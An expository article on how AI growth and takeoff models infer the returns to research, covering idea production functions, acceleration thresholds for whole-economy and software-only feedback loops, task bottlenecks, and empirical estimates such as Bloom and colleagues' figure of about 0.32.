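# How models of AI-driven growth and takeoff set their returns to research

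## What the returns to research are and why AI growth models need them

The returns to research are the amount of technological progress that an increase in research effort eventually produces. Economists use the idea to explain why rich countries keep getting richer. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence now use it to study what happens to an economy in which AI systems do the research. Some of their models end in explosive growth, meaning that world output rises by more than 30 percent a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, puts actual growth since 1900 at about 3 percent a year. Other models end in a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve far more quickly than they do now. All of these models need a number for the returns to research. No statistical office publishes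 one, so modellers have to infer it, mostly from past human research.

US economic growth has not risen in proportion to the number of researchers. Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, plots OECD figures in which US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from then until 2018, nearly tripling over the whole period. If tripling the number of researchers made technology advance three times as fast, US growth would have risen sharply. Instead, productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has grown many times over. Growth in income per person has also changed little. Jones (2002), *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts it at 1.75 percent a year between 1870 and 1929 and 1.95 percent a year between 1950 and 1994.

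Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists take the growth of output, subtract the part that extra workers, schooling and machines account for, and credit the rest to better technology. The remainder is a rough measure of technological progress because it also rises when workers move into jobs that suit them better, which involves no invention. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that it also depends on the model used to compute it. Research effort is no easier to measure. Economists usually count full-time researchers or, where only spending data exist, divide spending by what a researcher earns.

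### The idea production function

Adding researchers may not speed up progress proportionally, for two reasons. They may duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many people make less than twice as many discoveries in a year. This effect depends on how many people are working at the time. Each advance may also make the next one harder, so that a team of fixed size achieves less as technology improves.

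The standard equation, the idea production function, has one parameter for each:

growth of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology (TFP, when the subject is a whole economy), "growth of A" is its percentage rate of increase, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the current pace of progress from one percent more research effort. Doubling R doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41 percent if λ = 0.5, because much of the extra work is duplication. β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as technology improves. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same research effort if β = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β = 2.

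Some papers use φ (phi) instead of β, where φ = 1 − β. β describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of percentage improvements, while φ describes how they affect absolute improvements. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, so past discoveries help researchers add to the stock of knowledge, but each percentage gain still takes more research than the last. Absolute improvements get harder too only when β exceeds 1. "Ideas are getting harder to find" could therefore refer to either kind of improvement, but in this literature it nearly always means that percentage improvements are getting harder (β is above zero).

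The returns to research, r, combine the two parameters as r = λ/β. The reason for dividing one by the other comes out when one solves the equation, as Jones does in an appendix. Multiply both sides by A^β, add up over time, and the result is

A^β today = A^β at the start + βδ × (the sum of R^λ over all the years between)

The level of technology therefore depends on accumulated research. If R stays constant, A^β grows linearly, so technology keeps improving forever but at an ever smaller percentage rate. If R doubles permanently, the sum grows 2^λ times as fast, so A^β eventually becomes 2^λ times as high as it would have been, and A becomes 2^(λ/β) times as high. In the long run, one percent more research effort gives r percent more technology.

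### Reading r off two growth rates

There is a shortcut that avoids estimating λ and β separately, and much of the empirical work leans on it. It applies under balanced growth, a state in which growth rates are constant. If the growth rate of A is constant, then the right-hand side of the idea production function must be constant as well. R^λ is pushing it up and A^(−β) is pulling it down, and for the two to cancel, λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

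r = λ/β = (growth rate of technology) / (growth rate of research effort)

In a hypothetical economy where research effort grows by 4 percent a year and technology grows by 1 percent, r = 1/4 = 0.25. Each doubling of research effort raises technology by about 19 percent (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19), and doubling technology takes sixteen times the effort. If effort growth slowed to 2 percent a year, technology growth would eventually settle at 0.5 percent a year.

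Erdil and colleagues call this shortcut the naive method and recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work, but it can mislead away from balanced growth, particularly when λ is small. It also gives only r, the ratio of λ to β. In the invented economy, λ = 1 with β = 4 and λ = 0.5 with β = 2 both produce 0.25, and the two cases share a long-run growth rate but reach it at different speeds. Suppose a burst of hiring has pushed technology growth up to 2 percent, and effort then resumes its usual 4 percent growth. By Jones's formula for such transitions, technology growth falls to 1.5 percent, halfway back to its long-run rate of 1 percent, in about 10 years if β = 4 and about 20 years if β = 2. A forecaster looking a decade or two ahead therefore needs β as well as r.

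The value of r also depends on how A is measured. Someone studying chess programs could track a program's playing strength or the computing power it needs to reach a fixed strength, and the two series would give different values of r from the same research. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure for which steady exponential growth in effort should eventually produce steady exponential growth in A. Even then, an r for the density of transistors on a chip and an r for national TFP measure returns in different units. Jones converts gains in A into gains in output per person with another exponent, σ (sigma), the percentage rise in output per person from a one percent rise in A. He writes γ (gamma) for σλ/β, the effect of research on income, so γ equals r when σ = 1.

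### Growth that needs ever more researchers

The equation with β above zero goes back to Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which replied to models in which β is zero. The best known of these is Paul Romer's from 1990. When β is zero, A drops out of the right-hand side, leaving growth of A = δ · R^λ. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth forever. A larger number produces permanently faster growth, which economists call a scale effect. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts the scale effect, because their research effort had risen a great deal and their growth rates had not.

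Jones's alternative kept Romer's central insight that ideas are nonrival. A factory needs a separate machine for each worker, but once someone writes a spreadsheet program, a million people can use it at the same time. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more researchers make everyone richer. Jones changed the strength of this effect. With β above zero, more researchers raise the level of technology, but technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

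Suppose the population of the invented economy grows by 1 percent a year. The other 3 points of growth in research effort must then come from moving a rising share of people into research, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent. Once it levels off, research effort grows at 1 percent a year and technology at 0.25 percent. Better schooling has a similar limit, since nobody can spend more than a lifetime in school. That leaves population growth as the only lasting source of growth in research effort, so long-run technology growth equals r times population growth. This is called semi-endogenous growth. It is endogenous because it comes from research inside the model, but only partly, because its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

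Jones stresses that population growth explains only a minority of past growth. In a rough accounting, which itself has to assume a value for the returns to research, he credits it with around 20 percent of US growth since 1950. He attributes the rest to more schooling, a better match of people to jobs, a larger share of workers in research and other changes that cannot go on forever. A country can take many decades to reach the "long run" that these models describe.

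A later group of models fits the evidence on scale while keeping the older view that constant research effort can produce constant growth. *Growth Without Scale Effects* starts from the same postwar pattern of rising research and stagnant or declining growth. In models of this type, the number of products grows with the economy, and researchers spread out across them. Effort per product stays flat, so growth stays flat, even though β is zero for each product. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb tested the claim about β product by product in 2020, and Jones reports that they found β above zero essentially everywhere they looked. The finding does not settle every version of the argument, but it is a large part of why AI forecasters mostly start from the semi-endogenous equation.

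### When output can buy research

In the semi-endogenous model, research effort ultimately depends on the number of people, and in modern rich countries extra output does not increase the population. Davidson describes a loop that ran for most of history, in which new ideas raised food production, more food supported a larger population, and a larger population had more ideas. This loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children even as they grew wealthier. From then on, new ideas made people richer without increasing the population.

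AI systems that could do research would restore the feedback loop between output and research. Output can be spent on chips, chips can run AI researchers, and their discoveries raise output. Some discoveries would also improve the chips or the software, so that each chip could run more or better researchers. In growth theory's terms, research effort would become an accumulable input, one that rises when output rises, as the stock of machines already does.

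In the equation, A now affects its own growth in two opposite ways. Better technology still makes further progress harder, through A^(−β), but it also raises output, which increases R and speeds up progress through R^λ. Whether growth accelerates or fades depends on the relative strength of these two effects, and therefore on r. With human researchers, r governs how much growth a growing population can sustain, while with AI researchers it helps determine whether there is a steady growth rate at all.

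In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), fully automating research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, progress can slow even when machines design better machines. The paper cites the mathematician I. J. Good as an example of someone who treats full automation as sufficient. Good left r out of his 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

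There are also reasons to doubt that money could simply buy research effort. Microscopes, computers, DNA sequencers and the internet have automated parts of research for a century, yet US growth did not rise. Jones concedes that growth might have slowed without them, but he takes this as a sign that the simple story is incomplete. His more recent paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), attributes the problem to "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth would accelerate only after AI had taken over the vast majority of such steps. In AI research, the computing power needed for experiments may be another weak link. Cunningham and colleagues list it as a separate input alongside human labour and AI capabilities. If inputs like these run short, adding AI researchers produces less progress than the equation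 suggests when R counts only researchers.

Three families of model combine these pieces. Whole-economy growth models, such as those Davidson reviews, take a standard account of national or world growth, let AI replace human workers, and use TFP for A. Compute-centred takeoff models focus more narrowly on the software and chips that AI runs on, and estimate how quickly AI systems could improve them. Davidson's 2023 framework is an early example. Integrated economic models connect AI progress to investment and total output, so that a richer economy buys more chips, which are then used for more research.

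## How large the returns must be for growth to accelerate

The returns to research describe only half of the feedback loop between technology and research. The other half is how much extra research effort better technology makes possible, and that differs enormously from one model to another. Suppose 1 percent better technology eventually leads to 5 percent more research effort, and r = 0.3. The extra effort then yields 1.5 percent better technology, which is more than the improvement that started the round, so each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates. If 1 percent better technology led to only 2 percent more effort, the next round would bring 0.6 percent, and growth would fade. In general, growth accelerates when

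r × (percentage rise in research effort from 1 percent better technology) > 1

So there is no single value of r that is high enough. The required value depends on what the modeller lets technology buy.

### The whole economy

Let K stand for the accumulable inputs, including machines, chips and the AI workers that run on them. Production also needs things that nobody can add to by spending more, such as land, or work that only people can do. The fixed share, ν (nu), is the share of production that depends on them. With the fixed inputs held constant,

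output = A · K^(1−ν)

If ν = 0.1, then 1 percent more K raises output by about 0.9 percent. The production function is Cobb-Douglas, the standard form in which each input keeps a constant share of production however much of it there is. Two more assumptions complete the loop: the economy invests a constant share of its output in K, and research effort stays proportional to K, as it would if a constant portion of AI workers did research.

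If K rises by 1 percent while technology stays fixed, output and investment rise by only (1−ν) percent. Because investment has grown by less than K, K's growth rate falls by ν percent of its value. To keep that rate steady, technology has to improve by ν percent for every 1 percent rise in K. The same rise in K raises research effort by 1 percent, which in the long run improves technology by r percent. Growth therefore accelerates if r exceeds ν.

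The equations give the same answer. Ignoring wear and tear, and writing s for the share of output invested,

growth of K = s · A · K^(−ν)

growth of A = δ · K^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate of capital, K, is constant only when technology, A, grows ν times as fast as K, while the growth rate of A is constant only when A grows r times as fast as K. Both growth rates can be constant at once only if r = ν. Wherever the economy starts, the ratio of technology growth to capital growth settles at (ν + βr)/(1 + β), a weighted average of ν and r. When the ratio is between ν and r, both growth rates rise if r is larger than ν and fall if r is smaller.

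Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive the same threshold in a different form. They show that growth accelerates if and only if r + d > 1, where d is the returns to scale on inputs that output can buy (1−ν in the notation above). In their version research receives a constant share of output instead of a constant share of K, but this does not change the threshold. They take r as roughly 0.32 for the US economy, so d has to exceed about 0.68. They consider this easy to satisfy, because doubling every factory, worker and field should double output, so d would equal 1 if output could buy all of these. Then ν would be zero and any r above zero would be enough.

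The threshold is low because capital accumulates. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the extra capital produces more output, until K has risen by 1/ν percent. With ν = 0.1, a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to 10 percent more capital, and so to 10 percent more research effort. With a response this strong, growth can accelerate even if ideas are getting much harder to find.

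### When people still do part of the research

Suppose machines can do only a fraction a of research, and a fixed number of people do the rest. In Cobb-Douglas form, research effort is K^a times the human contribution raised to the power 1−a. A 1% increase in K then raises research effort by only a%, which raises technology by r·a% in the long run. The technology needed to keep K growing steadily is unchanged, so the condition for growth to accelerate becomes r·a > ν.

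In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) derived this result in different notation, and it let them argue that growth might explode without complete automation. In their worked example, machines do half of the tasks in production and half in research, and growth still explodes if 1 percent better technology raises output by more than half a percent. The example is generous, though, because its parameters amount to r = 2 in the notation used here, about six times the US figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use. With r = 0.3, half-automated research gives r·a = 0.15, far below the 0.5 that half-automated production requires.

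The condition also implies that automating production does more to accelerate growth than automating research. If machines do everything in production and land is the only fixed input, at 10 percent, then r = 0.3 meets the condition once machines do a third of research. If people still do 65 percent of production, r = 0.3 is too low even when machines do all of the research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek, similarly concludes that fully automating production would on its own raise growth dramatically, while fully automating research might not.

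### Software research on a fixed stock of chips

Most arguments about an intelligence explosion concern a much smaller loop. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes its simplest version. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find even better ones.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do, and C is the fixed stock of computing power. AI labour is then C·A. Putting it into the idea production function in place of R gives

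growth of A = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r exceeds 1. Only the software accumulates in this loop. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms gives the developer 1 percent more AI researchers but no more chips, so for growth to accelerate, the percentage improvement in software must exceed the percentage increase in research input.

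The balanced-growth shortcut estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so r is above 1 if efficiency has grown faster than effort. For example, if effort doubled every year and efficiency more than doubled, the conventional model would predict acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI labour rises one for one with efficiency. They multiply r by two elasticities, the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency and the response of research effort to those capabilities, and growth accelerates only if the product exceeds 1. If 1 percent better algorithms added only half a percent to effective research effort, perhaps because experiments also need chips, r would have to exceed 2. The threshold for r would fall below 1 if better algorithms made each AI researcher smarter as well as reducing the compute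 it needs, and effort rose more than one for one. If AI did a fraction a of software research and a fixed human staff did the rest, the condition would be r·a > 1.

Loops that include chips fall between the software loop and the whole economy. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a mainly qualitative analysis from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements, not estimates of r. Their ordering is expected, because a loop that also builds more chips turns each improvement into more research effort than a loop that only rewrites software. When several fields of research feed one another, the threshold depends on all the links between them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce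 Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for that case.

### One value of r, opposite verdicts

The difference between these loops is easiest to see by putting the same number, r = 0.3, into each of them.

| Loop | Extra research effort from 1% better technology | Required r | Outcome at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, everything automated, land share 0.1 | 10% | above 0.1 | growth accelerates |
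| Whole economy, research automated, people do 65% of production | about 1.5% | above 0.65 | growth slows |
| Software only, chips fixed | 1% | above 1 | growth slows |

The feedback loop is three times as strong as required for growth to accelerate if land is the only fixed input, but less than half as strong as required if people do 65 percent of production. The software-only loop is even weaker. If β = 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would cut the growth rate to about 62 percent of its previous level.

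An r of 0.3 for a whole economy is not an estimate for software. The comparison isolates only the effect of the model's structure, but that effect is large. Every result in the table would be the same for any r between 0.1 and 0.65. Whether r is 0.2 or 0.5 therefore matters less than whether AI replaces nearly all workers or only researchers. A forecast of acceleration may rest on an assumption about automation, even when the paper devotes far more space to the returns to research.

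Whether growth accelerates can also change within one economy as automation spreads. Suppose research is already fully automated and r stays at 0.3. As machines take over more of production, ν falls from 0.65, and growth starts to accelerate once ν drops below 0.3, when output can buy 70 percent of what production needs. If research is automated only as fast as production, the threshold is about 77 percent. For most of that transition, the model, correctly applied, would predict no acceleration. Seeing no sign of acceleration in an economy that had automated half of its work would therefore not refute the prediction for full automation.

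### Tasks that hold back the rest

All of these thresholds treat the shares ν and a as constants, but Aghion and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt that they are. Cobb-Douglas production keeps the shares constant because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that if the price of one good halves, people buy twice as much of it and spend the same amount. When tasks complement each other, the elasticity is below one. People then buy less than twice as much of the good whose price halved, so its share of spending falls.

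Aghion and colleagues apply this to automation. Machines make the tasks they can do cheaper, so those tasks shrink as a share of the economy, while the tasks that still need people take up more of it. Farming's share shrank in a similar way when tractors replaced horses. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol called the general pattern a "cost disease", in which slow-improving sectors absorb a growing share of spending. If some tasks permanently resist automation, ν rises towards 1 as capital accumulates, and in research a falls towards zero. The condition r·a > ν then fails for any finite r. Automation gives the economy a one-off lift, but in the long run the number of human researchers again determines its growth rate.

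The effect persists even when automation is nearly complete. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so people eventually do almost none of them. Capital's share of income still levels off at about a third, with the rest going to workers, and growth is steady. In a similar version for research, a fixed number of scientists concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks that only they can do, which permanently raises the growth rate but does not make growth accelerate.

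Some evidence suggests that the elasticity is below one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a statistical review of US studies that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The argument depends on the elasticity between individual tasks, which is not quite the same, but the range still suggests that constant shares are more a convenient assumption than an empirical finding.

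The reply is that full automation leaves no task to hold back the others. If machines can do everything, accumulating capital expands every task. Output is then proportional to A·K even if the tasks complement each other strongly, because none of them stays scarce. Aghion and colleagues accept this, and their own examples of runaway growth start by assuming full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu add that if AI takes over a constant 1 percent of today's tasks each year, growth is modest at first and becomes extremely fast near the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. The absence of a boom halfway through would therefore be weak evidence against one later.

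The speed of automation also matters. The steady growth in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues depends on machines taking over the remaining tasks slowly enough. If machines take them over quickly relative to investment, capital's share can approach 100 percent, and the economy behaves as if it were fully automated. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent runaway growth in their model if tasks are automated fast enough.

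This reply works only if "full" automation covers every essential task, including physical work and anything that laws or customers reserve for people, because one permanently scarce task is enough to restore the objection. Automation also does not produce land. A constant land share of 0.1 is a Cobb-Douglas assumption, and if land complements everything else, its share will rise as other inputs become abundant. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that no theoretical argument settles how large the share of such inputs will be, but they argue that the limits are far away. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, so output could grow perhaps a hundredfold before reaching those limits. They put the chance that fixed inputs block explosive growth at between 10 and 33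 percent, based on judgement rather than calculation.

Some tasks may also be easy to automate but hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speed has risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and are subject to thermodynamic limits. If both are essential, power plants limit growth more than computing does, even if a machine runs them perfectly.

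The assumption that an economy keeps paying for research may also be wrong. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation displaces the one before it and needs a human step to complete. If machines did the other steps almost instantly, a new product would be obsolete before its inventor earned anything from it. Firms would stop paying for the human step, and growth would taper off.

### Temporary surges, acceleration and infinite output

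Papers about AI and growth use words like "explosion" and "singularity" for quite different outcomes. The mildest is a temporary surge, in which automation lifts the economy to a higher level and growth then subsides. The surge can be very large, even with r far below every threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy whose tasks have an elasticity of substitution of one half, where AI supplies practically unlimited labour for 90 percent of them. People move to the other 10 percent, so each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. The automated tasks no longer hold output back, which contributes another factor of ten, and output rises a hundredfold. If this took ten years, growth would average 58 percent a year, well above the 30 percent that counts as explosive, but over fifty years it would average less than 10 percent.

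The hundredfold figure depends on AI labour being almost free. If AI raised the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Bottlenecks could also be tighter. With a quarter of tasks left to people and an elasticity of one third, the same formula gives an eightfold rise. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that numbers like these could keep growth below 30 percent.

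Software can also have temporary surges, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training an AI model takes two steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. A spurt also ends quickly if the software is already near its maximum performance. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of the chip's maximum speed, it can only double in speed once more. While a spurt lasts, it can satisfy the condition for acceleration and look exactly like the start of runaway growth.

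Growth can stay above 30 percent a year without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technological progress, so r plays no part, and investment buys AI workers as well as machines. If an AI able to replace a worker costs about $15,000 in computing hardware and power, and people save at least a fifth of their income, output grows at a constant 30 percent a year. The $15,000 figure comes from an uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much, they judge explosive growth unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

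Sustained acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues define it for AI as a growth rate that is higher when technology is better, with outside inputs such as human labour held constant. Growth can keep accelerating without anything becoming infinite. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do all production while technology improves at a steady rate for some unrelated reason. Output growth rises forever but is finite on any given date. They call this a Type I explosion, and they read Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045 as an example.

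In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. This happens if each doubling of technology takes a constant fraction less time than the one before, even if that fraction is small, because infinitely many doublings then take a finite amount of time. For example, if the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, all the doublings together take 20 years.

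The models with constant parameters all have this property. Once r exceeds ν, the growth rate of K eventually increases in proportion to its own square:

yearly rise in the growth rate = [β(r − ν)/(1 + β)] × (growth rate)²

A growth rate that obeys this equation reaches infinity in finite time. The same is true of the software-only loop when r exceeds 1. In these models, no value of r produces endless acceleration without a singularity, so a forecaster who uses them to predict endless acceleration is also predicting a singularity. How far r exceeds the threshold affects how soon the singularity comes.

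No real economy can produce infinite output, so at least one of the constants has to change before the predicted date. Land may become scarce, a task may prove hard to automate, or research may run into physical limits. The growth rate the economy reaches before then depends on how early the change happens, which can't be inferred from r.

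## Economy-wide estimates from modern data

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supplied the estimate behind the r of about 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the US economy. They begin from a simple identity:

growth of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage growth each researcher generates in a year. In the idea production function with λ = 1, it equals δ·A^(−β), so the rate at which it falls as technology improves gives β.

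### From spending to researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers from spending data. They take all investment by US firms and governments in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that covers research, software and original works of entertainment. They then divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired. If spending rises by 8 percent in a year and graduate earnings rise by 4 percent, research effort rises by about 4 percent. This method includes spending on laboratory equipment and assistants as well as scientists, and it gives more weight to highly paid researchers.

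On this measure, US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth fell by nearly half over the same period. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year, halving about every 14 years.

β is the ratio of this 5.1 percent annual fall in research productivity to the annual improvement in technology over the same period. TFP grew by about 1.65 percent a year on average, so β is about 5.1/1.65 ≈ 3.1 and r is about 1/3.1 ≈ 0.32.

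The balanced-growth shortcut gives a slightly higher answer from the same numbers, 1.65/4.3 ≈ 0.38, because growth was not balanced. Research productivity fell 5.1 percent a year. Rising effort accounts for 4.3 points of that fall, and the slowdown in TFP growth accounts for the other 0.8. Bloom and colleagues count the slowdown as further evidence that research is getting harder, while the shortcut leaves it out.

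The value of β also depends heavily on the assumption that λ = 1. If λ is lower, duplication explains some of the fall in output per researcher. With the same growth rates,

β = (4.3 × λ + 0.8) / 1.65

At λ = 0.4, β falls from the published 3.1 to about 1.5, but r = λ/β falls much less, from 0.32 to 0.26. A forecaster can therefore use the published r without worrying too much about λ, but should not combine the published β with a different λ.

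### Chips, crops and other fields

A fall in research productivity for the whole economy does not prove that any particular line of research is getting harder, because researchers may have spread out over more products, as the rival growth models assume. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for single fields in which they could match a measure of progress with the research that produced it. They could not do this for many of the fields they considered. The price of light, for example, fell partly because of electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant research. They therefore report only fields with usable data, which are not a random sample of technology.

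The table gives their main results, with r calculated as 1/β. For each crop, the first figure counts only research on better seeds, and the second also counts research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β if λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
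| Semiconductor industry TFP | 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | about 2.5 |
| Farm TFP, US research | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Farm TFP, world research | 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 9.9% / 6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3% / 4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.1% / 3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4% / rose 1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 | 0.40 / none |

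Research productivity fell in nearly every row, which is the paper's main finding, but the values of r differ by a factor of more than 30. Chips are the best-known example of research getting harder. Keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips still have by far the highest r, because the extra research produced so much progress. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, while corn yields grew by about 1.4 percent. Each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity by about 13 percent, whereas a doubling of corn yields would reduce it by about 96 percent at the corn estimate of 4.5.

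In chip research, ideas are getting harder to find when measured per year, but barely so when measured per doubling, which is the measure that belongs in the idea production function. A forecaster who knew only that chip research had become 18 times less productive would probably guess, wrongly, that r was low.

The chip figures are not evidence that the economy's r should be higher, because chip density and national TFP are different measures of progress. Even within the chip industry, r falls from about 5 to about 2.5 when progress is measured by TFP instead of density.

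The crop estimates depend heavily on which research is counted. Adding crop protection to seed research raises r for corn, soybeans and wheat by more than half. For cotton, it changes the sign of β, so that research seems to get easier as yields rise. Either version is defensible, because pesticides protect yields but a company may develop them to save labour.

### Which kind of productivity?

Converting r between models can introduce another error. TFP multiplies everything that labour and capital produce together. Many growth models instead attach A to labour alone, which makes it labour-augmenting technology. If labour's share of production is 0.65 and the economy is Cobb-Douglas, 1 percent better labour-augmenting technology raises TFP by only 0.65 percent. The conversion is therefore

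r for TFP = 0.65 × r for labour-augmenting technology

Erdil and colleagues, who reanalyse Bloom and colleagues' data, treat the series as ordinary TFP, with growth of 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014. On that reading, Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 already has the right units for the whole-economy condition r > ν. If 0.32 referred to labour-augmenting technology instead, it would become 0.32 × 0.65 ≈ 0.21 in TFP terms, and β would rise from 3.1 to about 4.8. Applying this conversion to a figure already in TFP terms would make it a third too low. A modeller who attaches A to labour alone has to convert the TFP figure in the other direction, to 0.32/0.65 ≈ 0.49.

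### Why older estimates look milder

Much of the earlier literature implies that research gets harder far more slowly than the Bloom estimate suggests. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, surveyed existing estimates and chose illustrative exponents consistent with them: 1/2 on the stock of ideas (φ), which makes β = 1/2, and 2/5 on research labour. If researchers are the only input, r = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, two and a half times the Bloom figure. The difference in β is larger. A doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to 71 percent of its former rate when β = 0.5, and to 12 percent when β = 3.1.

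Erdil and colleagues summarise two statistical reviews by Neves and Sequeira that reach similar results. The 2018 review covers the effect of the existing stock of ideas on new ones and finds only weakly diminishing returns, which corresponds to a small β. The 2020 review covers the effect of adding research inputs and finds fairly strongly diminishing returns, which corresponds to a λ well below 1.

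Part of the gap in β comes from the choice of λ. Using λ = 0.4 with Bloom and colleagues' growth rates lowers β from 3.1 to 1.5, as calculated above. Duplication cannot explain the remaining threefold gap.

The rest most likely comes from how output is measured. Several of the older studies count patents, often against the number of full-time researchers. Patent counts can grow as fast as the research workforce even while TFP growth stays constant. If the stock of patented ideas grows by 3.2 percent a year and the number of researchers by 4 percent, r is 0.8. This is consistent with an r of 0.32 for TFP if 1 percent more patented ideas raises TFP by 0.4 percent, because 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

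Patent counts depend on patent law as well as on research. If a court ruling or a new statute makes patents easier to obtain, the count rises without any change in research, and the estimate of r is too high. Comparisons between countries can also hide a rise in difficulty that all countries share, because a country with more researchers can still produce more patents than its neighbours while research gets harder everywhere.

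The TFP estimate is more suitable for forecasting economic output, because a forecaster who starts from patents must also estimate how much each patent adds to productivity. The older patent work is still a good reason to doubt that λ is 1, and therefore that β is 3.1, even for someone who accepts the r of 0.32.

Besiroglu and colleagues also question the habit of treating research as the work of researchers alone. They give research capital, meaning equipment and computers, an exponent of its own. Write κ (kappa) for this exponent, ℓ for the exponent on research labour and n for population growth. Technology in their model is labour-augmenting, so capital grows at the rate of technology plus population in the long run. Balancing the two sides of the idea production function gives

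β × (growth of A) = κ × (growth of A + n) + ℓ × n

and therefore

growth of A = (κ + ℓ) × n / (β − κ)

Raising κ increases the numerator of the fraction and shrinks the denominator, because faster growth leads to more research capital, which speeds up growth further. US academic research uses little capital. Equipment and software make up about 4 percent of direct research spending overall and around 6 percent in science and engineering. With β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.4, a capital share of 6 percent implies κ ≈ 0.026 and long-run technology growth of 0.9 times population growth. A share of 30 percent implies κ ≈ 0.17 and technology growth of 1.7 times population growth.

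Besiroglu and colleagues then estimated how much capital matters in deep learning, using data on 151 computer-vision models from publications between 2012 and 2021. They found that a competitive research sector built on deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering research. If such methods spread across research, their growth model predicts productivity growth of 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years. This prediction relies on the strong assumption that two image-recognition tasks represent research in general. The mechanism is more certain than the size of the effect. An r estimated from a period of labour-intensive research depends partly on the mix of people and machines in that period.

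### Two series that rise together

Even perfect data on the postwar US would not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. Research effort and TFP both climbed fairly steadily, so it is hard to tell whether progress per researcher fell because there were more researchers or because technology was more advanced. Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974 between the two series. A correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size by about 1 − ρ², so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart.

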